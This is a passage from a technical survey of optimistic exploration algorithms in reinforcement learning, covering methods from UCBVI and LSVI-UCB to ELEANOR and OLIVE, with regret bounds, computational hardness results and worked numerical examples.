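This may sound like a huge search, but Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, explain how extended value iteration avoids it. The trick is to treat the choice of model as part of the action. In each state, the agent picks an action and also picks, from that action's confidence set, the reward and transition probabilities it would most like to be true:

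$$v_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \max_{\tilde r,\, \tilde p} \left(\tilde r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s')\right).$$

This works because each state-action pair has its own set. The inner maximisation is easy for UCRL2's sets because it only requires moving as much probability as the set allows from the worst next states to the best one.

In this example, the forager from the first section is in the poor patch at step 2 of a three-step episode. It knows the rewards, so it knows that the last step is worth 1 in the rich patch and 0.2 in the poor one. It has tried moving at this step ten times and, by bad luck, reached the rich patch only twice, although the true chance is one half. Based on that observed frequency, it estimates that moving is worth $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. Staying is worth 0.4, so a greedy agent would keep choosing to stay.

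Suppose the confidence set for moving lets the agent shift 0.3 of the probability. In the best model, moving then succeeds half the time and is worth 0.6. If the agent has stayed 40 times, its confidence set for staying is about half as wide. In the best model, staying then has a 15% chance of ending in the rich patch and is worth 0.52, so the optimistic agent moves.

The agent repeats this calculation only when the number of times it has tried some state-action pair has doubled since the last calculation. Until then, it keeps the same policy.

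### UCBVI

UCBVI, short for "upper confidence bound value iteration", is the closest counterpart of UCB1. Azar and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step with

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a),\; H \right\}, \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a),$$

and in each state takes the action with the highest $Q$. The bonus $b_h$ covers the likely error in the average next value.

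Here is the backup for the forager with a bonus from Hoeffding's inequality. The next value lies between 0 and 1, so at a failure probability of 1% the bonus is $\sqrt{\ln 100/(2n)}$. (The regret proof uses a much smaller failure probability, because the bounds must hold for every pair, step and episode at once.)

| Action | Tries | Reward | Average next value | Bonus | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
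| Stay | 40 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Move | 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The agent moves. The poor patch now has an optimistic value of 0.84 at step 2, compared with a true value of 0.6. The calculation for step 1 uses this optimistic value, so uncertainty about moving at step 2 also affects earlier choices.

Chen and colleagues describe a better bonus based on Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the next value:

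$$b_h(s,a) = c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\, L}{n}} + c_2\frac{HL}{n},$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of one over the failure probability, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Staying always leads to the same place, so its variance is zero and only the second term remains. After 1,000 tries, with $c_2 = 1$ and the range of 1 in place of $H$, the bonus for staying is 0.005, compared with 0.048 under Hoeffding's inequality.

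### Why UCBVI's regret is low

The argument for UCB1 carries over by induction backward through the episode. If the optimistic values at step $h+1$ are at least as high as the true ones, and the bonus covers the estimation error, then the optimistic values at step $h$ are also at least as high as the true ones. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic value of the starting state and the value of the agent's policy. This gap comes from the bonuses and estimation errors along the agent's path, and the bonuses shrink with each visit, as in a bandit.

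Chen and colleagues add up the bonuses with a short calculation. Ignoring logarithms, the main part of each bonus is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over all steps and episodes is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{1}{n}} \times \sqrt{\sum \mathrm{Var}}.$$

The first sum is about $SAH$, because each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step contributes $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, a sum that grows only logarithmically. The second is about $KH^2$, because the variances of the steps in an episode add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most $H^2$. The square root of their product is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of order $H^2$ at every step, or $H^3$ per episode, which makes the bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

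No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret better than $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Chen and colleagues use a hard example with a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a dead state, which gives no reward and has no exit. In the good state, every action leads to the dead state with a probability of about $1/H$, but at each step one action has a probability lower than the rest by about $\varepsilon/H^2$. Choosing a worse action at every step loses a constant fraction of $\varepsilon$ in expected reward per episode, since each move to the dead state loses up to $H$ in reward. Because the difference in probability is so small, finding the safer action takes about $AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Spreading the problem over many good states adds the factor $S$.

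UCBVI's full regret bound is $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3$, up to logarithmic factors. The second term does not grow with the number of episodes $K$, but it can exceed the first for many episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, the second term is 4 million, and the first reaches that value only after 40 million episodes. Researchers call this initial period the burn-in.

The MVP algorithm (short for "monotonic value propagation") removes the burn-in. Like UCRL2, it updates its model of a pair only when the number of times it has tried that pair has doubled. The proof is complicated because the value estimates depend on the same data as the model. But because updates are rare, there are few enough possible histories of counts for the proof to cover them all. MVP's regret is at most $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes. As of November 2026, Chen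 and colleagues knew of no other online algorithm with an optimal bound and no burn-in. They also point out that UCBVI may not need one, since nobody has proved that its regret is worse than MVP's.

### Q-learning with upper confidence bounds

UCBVI and MVP store a model, which takes $S^2AH$ counts. Q-learning stores only the $SAH$ action values and adjusts one of them after each step. In 2018 Jin and colleagues added a bonus to it:

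$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_n\left\{r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_n\right\}, \qquad b_n = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3 L}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. All values start at $H$, the highest possible total reward.

With a learning rate of $\eta_n = 1/n$, the value estimate would be a plain average over all past tries, including early ones when the next state's value was still far too high. Jin and colleagues use $\eta_n = (H+1)/(H+n)$, which gives recent tries more weight. For a horizon of 20 and the hundredth try, the rate is 0.175 instead of 0.01. Chen and colleagues show why this limits how much errors grow. An error at one step has a total weight of at most $1 + 1/H$ in all later updates to the preceding step, so over the whole horizon it can grow by a factor of at most $(1 + 1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72.

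Saving memory and computation increases regret somewhat. The table shows the main terms of the regret bounds for the process with 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total reward in an episode is at most 20.

| Method | Regret | Average loss per episode over a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Hoeffding bonus | $\sqrt{SAH^5K}$ | 0.40 |
| Q-learning, Bernstein bonus | $\sqrt{SAH^4K}$ | 0.09 |
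| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 0.02 |
| MVP | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 0.02 |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 0.02 |

More complicated versions of Q-learning reach the optimal rate after a burn-in. Researchers do not yet know whether a method that stores no model can be optimal from the start.

### Does a longer horizon make learning harder?

Part of the dependence on $H$ comes from the scale of the total reward, which can be larger in a longer episode. Another part arises because the transition probabilities can differ at every step, which gives the agent $H$ times as many of them to learn. To remove both, researchers study processes with the same transition probabilities at every step and a total reward of at most 1 per episode.

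In July 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved a regret bound of

$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$$

for such processes, up to logarithms of everything except $H$. The horizon does not appear at all. The main term matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees one of $S$ situations before each choice but cannot influence the next one. In the long run, then, having to plan ahead adds almost nothing to the amount of data an agent needs in the worst case.

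The optimal values change with the number of steps left, so the confidence bounds had to cover $H$ different value functions. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that values can only fall as fewer steps remain. If there are ten states and the agent rounds their values down to multiples of 0.01, each value can drop at most 100 times, so there are at most 1,001 distinct value functions however long the episode is. Simple rounding can inflate the variance, so their algorithm rounds only the values that are far from the average.

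The result matters more for theory than for practice. With 10 states and 5 actions, the new bound's second term, $S^8A^3$, is 12.5 billion, and the bound gives no useful guarantee until the number of episodes exceeds that. An earlier bound, $\sqrt{SAK\log H} + S^2A\log H$, has a second term of about 1,500 when the horizon is 20. That term would be as large as the new one only if $\log H$ were 25 million.

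### Optimistic models and optimistic values

UCRL2 searches for the best plausible model, while UCBVI adds a bonus to its value estimates. In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) proved that in episodic tabular problems, every method that searches over plausible models is equivalent to one that adds a suitable bonus.

The forager shows the idea. Moving had an estimated next value of 0.36, and shifting 0.3 of the probability from the poor patch to the rich one raised this to 0.6. The agent could have kept the estimated model and added a bonus of $0.3 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.24$, with the same result. In general, the bonus is the most that the average next value can rise when the transition probabilities vary within their confidence set:

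$$b_h(s,a) = \max_{\tilde p \,\in\, \text{confidence set}} \sum_{s'} \left(\tilde p(s') - \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\right) V_{h+1}(s').$$

If every possible next state has the same value, this bonus is zero, because it makes no difference where the action leads.

The proof has to show that optimising each pair separately solves the joint problem. Neu and Pike-Burke describe a policy by how often it visits each pair at each step. Finding the best policy for a known model is then a linear programme, but when the model is unknown, the constraints multiply visit frequencies by transition probabilities. These products make the problem non-convex, and so hard in general. They replace each product with a single variable, the probability of making a particular transition at a particular step. The problem becomes convex, and its dual is value iteration with the bonus above. The argument needs a separate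 convex confidence set for each pair at each step.

The equivalence lets researchers analyse an algorithm using its models and run it using bonuses, but some bonuses are still better than others. A set that covers all $S$ transition probabilities of a state-action pair has to be wider than a bound on just the average value of the next state. In Neu and Pike-Burke's comparison, the model-based methods therefore do worse by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ or more in the worst case. UCRL2's sets are loose in this sense, which affects how it compares with posterior sampling.

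### When one table was too hard to optimise

All the methods so far run in polynomial time, but the first serious computational difficulty in tabular problems arose in processes that never restart. Without episodes, the usual benchmark is the highest long-run average reward per step, $\rho^*$, and regret after $T$ steps is the sum of $\rho^* - r_t$ over those steps.

The difficulty of such a process depends on how much reward the agent loses by being in the wrong place. UCRL2's bound is $DS\sqrt{AT}$, where the diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, by the quickest route. A better measure is the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. For a forager that goes on forever, the span is 2, because each attempt to leave the poor patch succeeds half the time, so starting there loses two steps' reward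 on average. If getting back from the rich patch to the poor one took 1,000 steps, the diameter would be 1,000, but the span would still be 2, since the forager has no reason to go back.

REGAL, which Bartlett and Tewari published in 2009, replaced $D$ with the span in the regret bound by restricting the search to models with a small span. The span depends on all the states together, so the agent could no longer choose the transition probabilities of each state-action pair separately, and extended value iteration no longer applied. Nobody knew how to run REGAL efficiently, but the learning problem itself had not been proved hard.

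It took 15 years to close the gap completely. In 2018 Fruit and colleagues matched REGAL's bound with an efficient algorithm, SCAL, which clips the values during planning so that their span stays below a given limit. A year later, Zhang and Ji reached the optimal regret of $\sqrt{\text{span} \times SAT}$ with an algorithm called EBF. But EBF relied on an oracle, a subroutine they assumed could solve a difficult optimisation problem. Both algorithms also needed a limit on the span as an input.

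Boone and Zhang's PMEVI-DT was the first algorithm to combine optimal regret with polynomial running time, and it does not need to know the span. It estimates from the data how much better one state is than another and keeps the values in extended value iteration consistent with those estimates. It also limits the iteration's optimism about each transition to a variance-based bonus like the one in UCBVI.

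Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculated that PMEVI-DT's regret bound becomes optimal only after a burn-in of $\text{span}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps. With a span of 10, 10 states and 5 actions, that is about $10^{64}$ steps. Their algorithm, FOCUS, needs about $\text{span}^2S^3A$ steps, or 500,000 in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms. It is also the first bonus-based method to reach the optimal rate for average reward. FOCUS treats the average-reward problem as a discounted one with a discount factor of $1 - 1/T$, uses a Bernstein bonus and clips the span. At each update, it repeats value iteration until the values converge, so that each plan makes full use of the data.

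FOCUS also does better on easy problems. Its main regret term depends on how random the transitions are, so its regret hardly grows with time when they are deterministic. Knowing the span in advance would still help early on. Zamir and colleagues proved that every algorithm that doesn't know the span has an additional regret term of at least $\text{span}^2SA$, while FOCUS has one of $\text{span} \times S^2A$ when it knows the span.

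## Optimism with features: local bonuses and global optimism

Bonuses based on counts of past tries fail when states almost never repeat. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, so nearly every state it meets has a count of zero. Every action then gets the same maximal bonus, so the bonuses give no guidance. The agent must instead judge how much it knows about a new state from its experience of similar ones.

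The standard approach is to describe each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, called features. For a robot, they might include its speed and its distance from the nearest wall. If rewards and values depend on the features in a simple enough way, the agent learns something from one trial about every state with similar features.

### From counts to directions

The linear bandit is the simplest case. Each option has a known feature vector $\phi$, and its expected reward is $\phi^\top\theta$, the sum of its features multiplied by unknown weights $\theta$. The agent estimates the weights by regularised least squares:

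$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = \Lambda^{-1} \sum_i \phi_i r_i,$$

where $i$ runs over past rounds and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes $\Lambda$ invertible. The matrix $\Lambda$ takes the place of a count. It records how much data the agent has in each direction of the feature space.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in the directions with many data and wide in the others:

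$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Lambda\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \beta^2,$$

where $\beta$ depends on the confidence level. An optimistic agent rates an option at the highest $\phi^\top\theta$ for any $\theta$ in this set. To find it, write $\theta = \hat\theta + \Lambda^{-1/2}u$, where $u$ is any vector of length at most $\beta$. The option's value is then $\phi^\top\hat\theta + (\Lambda^{-1/2}\phi)^\top u$. This is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\Lambda^{-1/2}\phi$ and has length $\beta$, which gives

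$$\phi^\top\hat\theta + \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}.$$

The second term is the exploration bonus.

For example, suppose a customer rates dishes by two features, noodles and fish. The customer has eaten plain noodles 100 times and plain fish once, so, ignoring $\lambda$, $\Lambda$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The estimated weights are 0.5 for noodles and 0.2 for fish, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

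| Dish | Features | Estimate | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | (1, 0) | 0.5 | $0.5\sqrt{1/100} = 0.05$ | 0.55 |
| Fish | (0, 1) | 0.2 | $0.5\sqrt{1} = 0.50$ | 0.70 |
| Noodles with fish | (1, 1) | 0.7 | $0.5\sqrt{1/100 + 1} \approx 0.50$ | 1.20 |

The customer has never eaten noodles with fish, but the dish still has a sensible bonus, nearly all of which comes from the fish. After one plate of noodles with fish, the bonus for plain fish falls from 0.50 to 0.35, almost as much as it would after another plate of plain fish. The noodles' contribution is already well known, so the plate mostly gives information about the fish.

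In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) interpret $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ as the effective number of samples in the direction $\phi$. This number is 100 for noodles and 1 for fish. If every option has its own feature, the effective number is an ordinary count $n$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, as in MBIE-EB.

The regret argument for UCB1 also applies here. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the regret in each round is at most twice the chosen option's bonus. The bonuses add up as they did for UCBVI. Ignoring logarithms, the sum of $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ over $T$ rounds is about $d$, so total regret is at most about $\beta\sqrt{dT}$. Since $\beta$ has to be about $\sqrt{d}$, the bound is $d\sqrt{T}$.

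The number of options does not appear in this bound. Suppose each of the 100 on-off switches from the first section adds its own unknown amount to the reward, with no amounts for pairs. An agent that treats the $10^{30}$ settings as separate arms has a regret bound of order $10^{15}\sqrt{T}$, while the linear bound is of order $100\sqrt{T}$.

### Choosing from too many options to list

The agent can compute every index when there are few options. With 1,000 options and 100 features, this takes about 10 million operations per round. The switches have too many settings for the agent to compute an index for each one.

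If the agent knew the true amounts, it could find the best setting at once by turning on every switch with a positive amount. This no longer works with the bonus, because $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ contains a term for every pair of switches. The true reward has no such terms, but the optimistic agent has to maximize an objective that includes them, and pair terms made the original switch problem NP-hard.

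The settings are the corners of a cube, which is a polytope (a region with flat faces). The index is a convex function of $\phi$, so its highest value over a polytope is always at a corner. Finding the best corner is hard because a corner can be better than all its neighbours and still be far from the best, and this cube has $2^{100}$ corners. Finding the lowest point of a convex function is easy, by contrast, because every downhill path leads there.

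A short reduction shows that the step is NP-hard. Take any network of $d$ nodes and try to divide the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible running between the groups. This problem, called maximum cut, is NP-hard. Now give each node a switch. The number of links between "on" nodes and "off" nodes is

$$\sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (\phi_i - \phi_j)^2,$$

which is a quadratic function of the switches. Some record of past trials makes $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ proportional to this sum, apart from an extra term too small to change which division is best. If all the rewards in that record were zero, the estimate $\hat\theta$ is also zero, and the setting with the highest index is a maximum cut.

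Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, analysed two optimistic algorithms for linear bandits. The first uses an ellipsoid. Its regret depends on $d$ and $T$ in an essentially optimal way, but choosing an option may be intractable when the options form a polytope. The second replaces the ellipsoid with a slightly larger set that has flat faces:

$$\left\| \Lambda^{1/2}(\theta - \hat\theta) \right\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\beta,$$

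where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. This set contains the ellipsoid, so it is at least as likely to contain the true weights. It also has only $2d$ corners. For any option, the most favourable weights in the set are at one of these corners, so the agent can take the corners one at a time. Once it fixes the weights, finding the best option in a polytope is a linear programme, which is fast to solve. With 100 switches, the agent solves 200 linear programmes instead of comparing $10^{30}$ settings.

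The larger set can increase a bonus by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$, and the regret bound grows by the same factor, which is ten for 100 switches. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) later improved the regret bound for the ellipsoidal method. Researchers call this version OFUL or LinUCB. It is fast when the agent can list its options, but the ellipsoidal bonus is still just as hard to maximise over a polytope.

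### Linear MDPs and LSVI-UCB

In a decision process, the bonus also has to travel backwards through planning. Jin and colleagues showed that this works in a linear MDP, where the features determine both the rewards and the transitions:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The agent knows the features $\phi$ but not $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$. When the features are nonnegative and add up to 1, every action is a mixture of $d$ basic actions. For an action with features $(0.7, 0.3)$, the next state comes from the first basic action's distribution 70% of the time and from the second's 30% of the time. A tabular process is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

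With infinitely many states, $\mu_h$ can have infinitely many parameters, so the agent can never learn the transition probabilities in full. It does not need to. For any function $V$ of the next state,

$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)^\top w_V, \qquad \text{where } w_V = \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\,V(s').$$

The average next value is therefore a linear function of the features with $d$ weights, however complicated $V$ is, even if $V$ includes square-root bonuses. This property makes local bonuses work in linear MDPs.

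The algorithm, LSVI-UCB, adds a bonus to a classical method called least-squares value iteration (LSVI). Before each episode it works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. For each past episode, it takes the reward received at step $h$ and adds the current optimistic value of the state that came next. This is the target.
2. It fits weights $w_h$ that predict the targets from the features, by regularised least squares.
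3. It sets $Q_h(s,a) = \min\{w_h^\top\phi(s,a) + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\}$.

During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_h$ in each state.

The fit can use past data to predict the value of an action in a state that the agent has never seen. Its prediction is a weighted sum of past targets. The same weights applied to the past feature vectors give the new feature vector (again ignoring $\lambda$). Because transitions are linear in the features, the same weights applied to the past transition distributions also give the transition distribution for the new state and action.

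The targets contain value estimates that depend on the same data as the fit, so the proof bounds the error for every value function the algorithm could produce. Each such function depends on the matrix $\Lambda$, which has about $d^2$ entries, so bounding the error for all of them requires $\beta$ to be proportional to $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. The regret after $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

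LSVI-UCB was the first algorithm for linear MDPs to achieve both polynomial running time and polynomial sample complexity without a simulator or further assumptions. Neither bound depends on the number of states. The running time is about $d^2AHK^2$, because in every episode the agent re-evaluates the next state from each past transition. With 10 features, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, a million episodes take about $10^{16}$ operations.

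A later algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, reduces the regret to $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It gives more weight to less noisy data and rarely updates its value estimates. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves the regret bound and shows that the algorithm is computationally efficient. Linear MDPs therefore have no statistical-computational gap when the agent can list its actions.

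Real problems are rarely exactly linear. Jin and colleagues proved that if the linear description of rewards and transitions is off by at most $\zeta$, a version of LSVI-UCB with a larger bonus has additional regret of about $\zeta dH^2$ per episode, which more data do not reduce. With 10 features, a horizon of 20 and an error of 0.001, the additional regret is about 4 units of reward out of a possible 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

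### Where local bonuses fail

The linear MDP assumption is stronger than value iteration needs. It makes the average of every function of the next state linear, but an agent that uses only linear value functions needs this only for those functions. The weaker condition is linear Bellman completeness. For every step $h$ and every weight vector $\theta$ that gives bounded values, there must be a vector $\theta'$ such that, for all states and actions,

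$$\phi_h(s,a)^\top\theta' = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} \phi_{h+1}(s',a')^\top\theta \,\middle|\, s,a\right].$$

In other words, one step of value iteration turns any linear value function into another linear one.

Every linear MDP meets this condition, but the reverse is not true. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) write in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* that the condition also covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory. They add that LSVI needs the condition to succeed, since its estimates can diverge without it.

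A two-step process shows why bonuses cause problems. At step 2 the state is a number $x$, which can be $-1$, 0 or 1. The only action there has features $(1, x)$, so a linear value function has the form $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$. At step 1 the agent chooses between two actions that give no immediate reward. Action A always leads to $x = 0$, and action B leads to $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ with equal probability. The average of $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$ is $\theta_0$ after either action, so both actions can have the same features, $(1, 0)$, and the process still satisfies linear Bellman completeness. It is not a linear MDP, because in a linear MDP two actions with the same features must lead to the same distribution of next states.

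Now suppose the agent has taken action A 98 times and action B twice, reaching $x = 1$ once and $x = -1$ once. At step 2, $\Lambda$ has 100 and 2 on its diagonal, and the bonuses are

$$\beta\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}} = 0.1\beta \quad \text{at } x = 0, \qquad \beta\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.71\beta \quad \text{at } x = \pm 1.$$

Carried back one step, these bonuses raise the value of A by $0.1\beta$ and the value of B by $0.71\beta$. But A and B have the same features, so a linear function must give them the same value. The least-squares fit gives both about $0.11\beta$, which is $0.6\beta$ too low for B. In a longer process, this error enters the targets for the previous step. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, warn that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

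A linear bonus would avoid the problem, but it would not favor all the poorly known states. Raising $\theta_1$ increases the value at $x = 1$ and lowers it at $x = -1$ by the same amount. Raising $\theta_0$ by $0.71\beta$ covers all three states, but it adds the same amount to each, so the agent has no reason to prefer the poorly known ones.

The example also suggests a remedy. The agent has poor estimates of the values at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, but a good estimate of their average, $\theta_0$, which its 100 visits have determined to within $0.1\beta$. The value of action B depends only on this average, so a bonus much smaller than $0.71\beta$ would have been enough.

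### ELEANOR: optimism at the start state

Instead of adding a bonus in every state, Zanette and colleagues make only the value of the starting state optimistic. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, keeps every value function linear and shifts its weights. Before each episode it solves

$$\max_{\bar\theta_1,\dots,\bar\theta_H}\; \max_a\, \phi_1(s_1,a)^\top\bar\theta_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar\theta_h = \hat\theta_h(\bar\theta_{h+1}) + \xi_h, \quad \xi_h^\top\Lambda_h\,\xi_h \le \alpha_h,$$

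and also requires the resulting values to stay within the allowed range. Here $\hat\theta_h(\bar\theta_{h+1})$ is the least-squares fit at step $h$ when the targets use the weights $\bar\theta_{h+1}$, $\xi_h$ is the shift, and $\alpha_h$ limits its size. The agent chooses the shifts for all steps together so that they give the highest value at the start. This is global optimism.

In the two-step example with $\alpha_2 = \beta^2$, the best shift at step 2 raises $\theta_0$ by $0.1\beta$ and leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged. The values of actions A and B each rise by $0.1\beta$, which is the actual uncertainty about their average next value.

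The agent may still underestimate some later states, because raising the value of one can lower the value of another. The regret proof allows this because it requires only that the predicted value at the start be at least the true optimal value.

With rewards between 0 and 1, ELEANOR's regret is at most about $dH^2\sqrt{K}$. This is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ smaller than the original bound for LSVI-UCB, although ELEANOR covers a wider class of problems. The bound is smaller because ELEANOR's value functions include no bonuses. They are linear with only $d$ weights, so the proof has far fewer functions to cover. Zanette and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for their setting.

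The guarantee weakens gradually if the features are imperfect. The inherent Bellman error $\mathcal{I}$ is the largest error in the best linear approximation after one step of value iteration, and it is zero under linear Bellman completeness. When total reward is at most 1, this error adds about $H\sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}$ to the regret per episode. With $d = 100$ features, a horizon of $H = 20$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$, the added regret is about 0.2 per episode.

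The optimisation problem is hard to solve because each target contains a maximum over the actions available in the next state, and the maximising action depends on the weights the agent is choosing. If the agent fixed the maximising action for every next state seen so far, the constraints would be convex and the problem would be easy, but there can be a huge number of action combinations to try. With a horizon of one, there are no later steps, so ELEANOR reduces to LinUCB with its closed-form bonus.

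Zanette and colleagues acknowledge that ELEANOR is hard to implement efficiently, but they do not consider this a fundamental barrier. They note that methods such as REGAL had the same difficulty in average-reward tabular problems, and that later work made progress on it.

### OLIVE and version spaces

OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination) extends global optimism beyond linear functions. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for problems with rich observations such as images. The agent starts with a set of $N$ candidate value functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent. It keeps a version space, the set of candidates that its data have not yet ruled out.

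OLIVE tests candidates by their average Bellman error. For a candidate $f$, a policy $\pi$ and a step $h$, this is

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(s_h,a_h) - r_h - f(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\right],$$

where the agent follows $\pi$ before step $h$ and then takes the actions that $f$ rates highest. The optimal value function has an average error of zero under every policy, because it satisfies the Bellman equation in every state. Each round has four parts:

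1. The agent picks the surviving candidate that predicts the highest value at the start.
2. It follows that candidate's policy for a number of episodes. If the average Bellman errors add up to almost nothing, it stops and outputs the policy.
3. Otherwise it picks a step where the error is large and collects new episodes with the same policy, but with a random action at that step. The random action lets it use the same data to test candidates that would have chosen differently.
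4. It eliminates every candidate whose average Bellman error on these data is too large.

The forager from the first section illustrates a round. Suppose that in the most optimistic candidate, moving to the rich patch always succeeds. This candidate predicts a total of 2 from the poor patch, and its policy is to move at steps 1 and 2 and stay at step 3. In reality, each move succeeds half the time.

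| Step | Where the prediction fails | Average Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts 2 for moving; the next state's predicted value averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Half the time, the forager is still in the poor patch, where the candidate predicts 1 for moving but the next value averages 0.6 | ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 3 | Nowhere | 0 |

The errors add up to 0.7, the gap between the predicted value of 2 and the policy's true value of 1.3. The two are always equal because each step's prediction cancels against the next in the sum. The agent therefore eliminates this candidate and all others with a large error at step 1. The policy it followed was the best one, but the agent cannot know that while the set still contains candidates that predict a higher value.

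Optimism guarantees the quality of the final policy. Without sampling error, OLIVE never eliminates the optimal value function, so the highest surviving prediction is never below the optimal value. If the chosen policy achieves that prediction, it must be optimal.

The number of rounds depends on the Bellman rank $M$. Each step has a table with a row for every candidate's policy and a column for every candidate. Each entry is the average Bellman error of the column's candidate under the row's policy. The Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables. In a tabular process it is at most the number of states, because the error under any policy is a weighted average of one error per state. A process with complicated images but few hidden states also has a low Bellman rank if the candidates use only the current image.

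Suppose OLIVE picks a candidate that has passed every earlier test at step $h$ but now fails at that step under its own policy. The new policy's row cannot be a combination of the earlier rows, because the candidate had an error of zero in all of them. Each test at step $h$ therefore adds an independent row, so there can be at most $M$ tests per step and $MH$ in total. Jiang and colleagues extend this argument to noisy data and prove that, when total reward is at most 1, OLIVE finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

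$$\frac{M^2H^3A\,\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\delta$ is the failure probability.

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and each value rounded to one of 100 levels, there are $10^{2000}$ possible tables of values, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 4,600. OLIVE's running time, however, grows with the number of candidates itself, because the algorithm as written goes through them one by one. Jiang and colleagues call this its biggest drawback.

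### OLIVE's step is NP-hard even in small processes

Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) proved in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* that no polynomial-time search can find the most optimistic candidate in general unless P = NP, even when the process has few enough states to fit in a table.

They write OLIVE's step as a joint choice of a value function $g$ and a policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{g,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_0}[g(s)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\left[A\,\mathbf{1}\{a = \pi(s)\}\,\big(g(s) - r - g(s')\big)\right] = 0 \;\text{ for each earlier round } i.$$

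Here $D_0$ contains starting states and $D_i$ contains the transitions from round $i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a = \pi(s)\}$ keeps only the transitions where the random action matches the policy, and the factor $A$ corrects for the dropped transitions.

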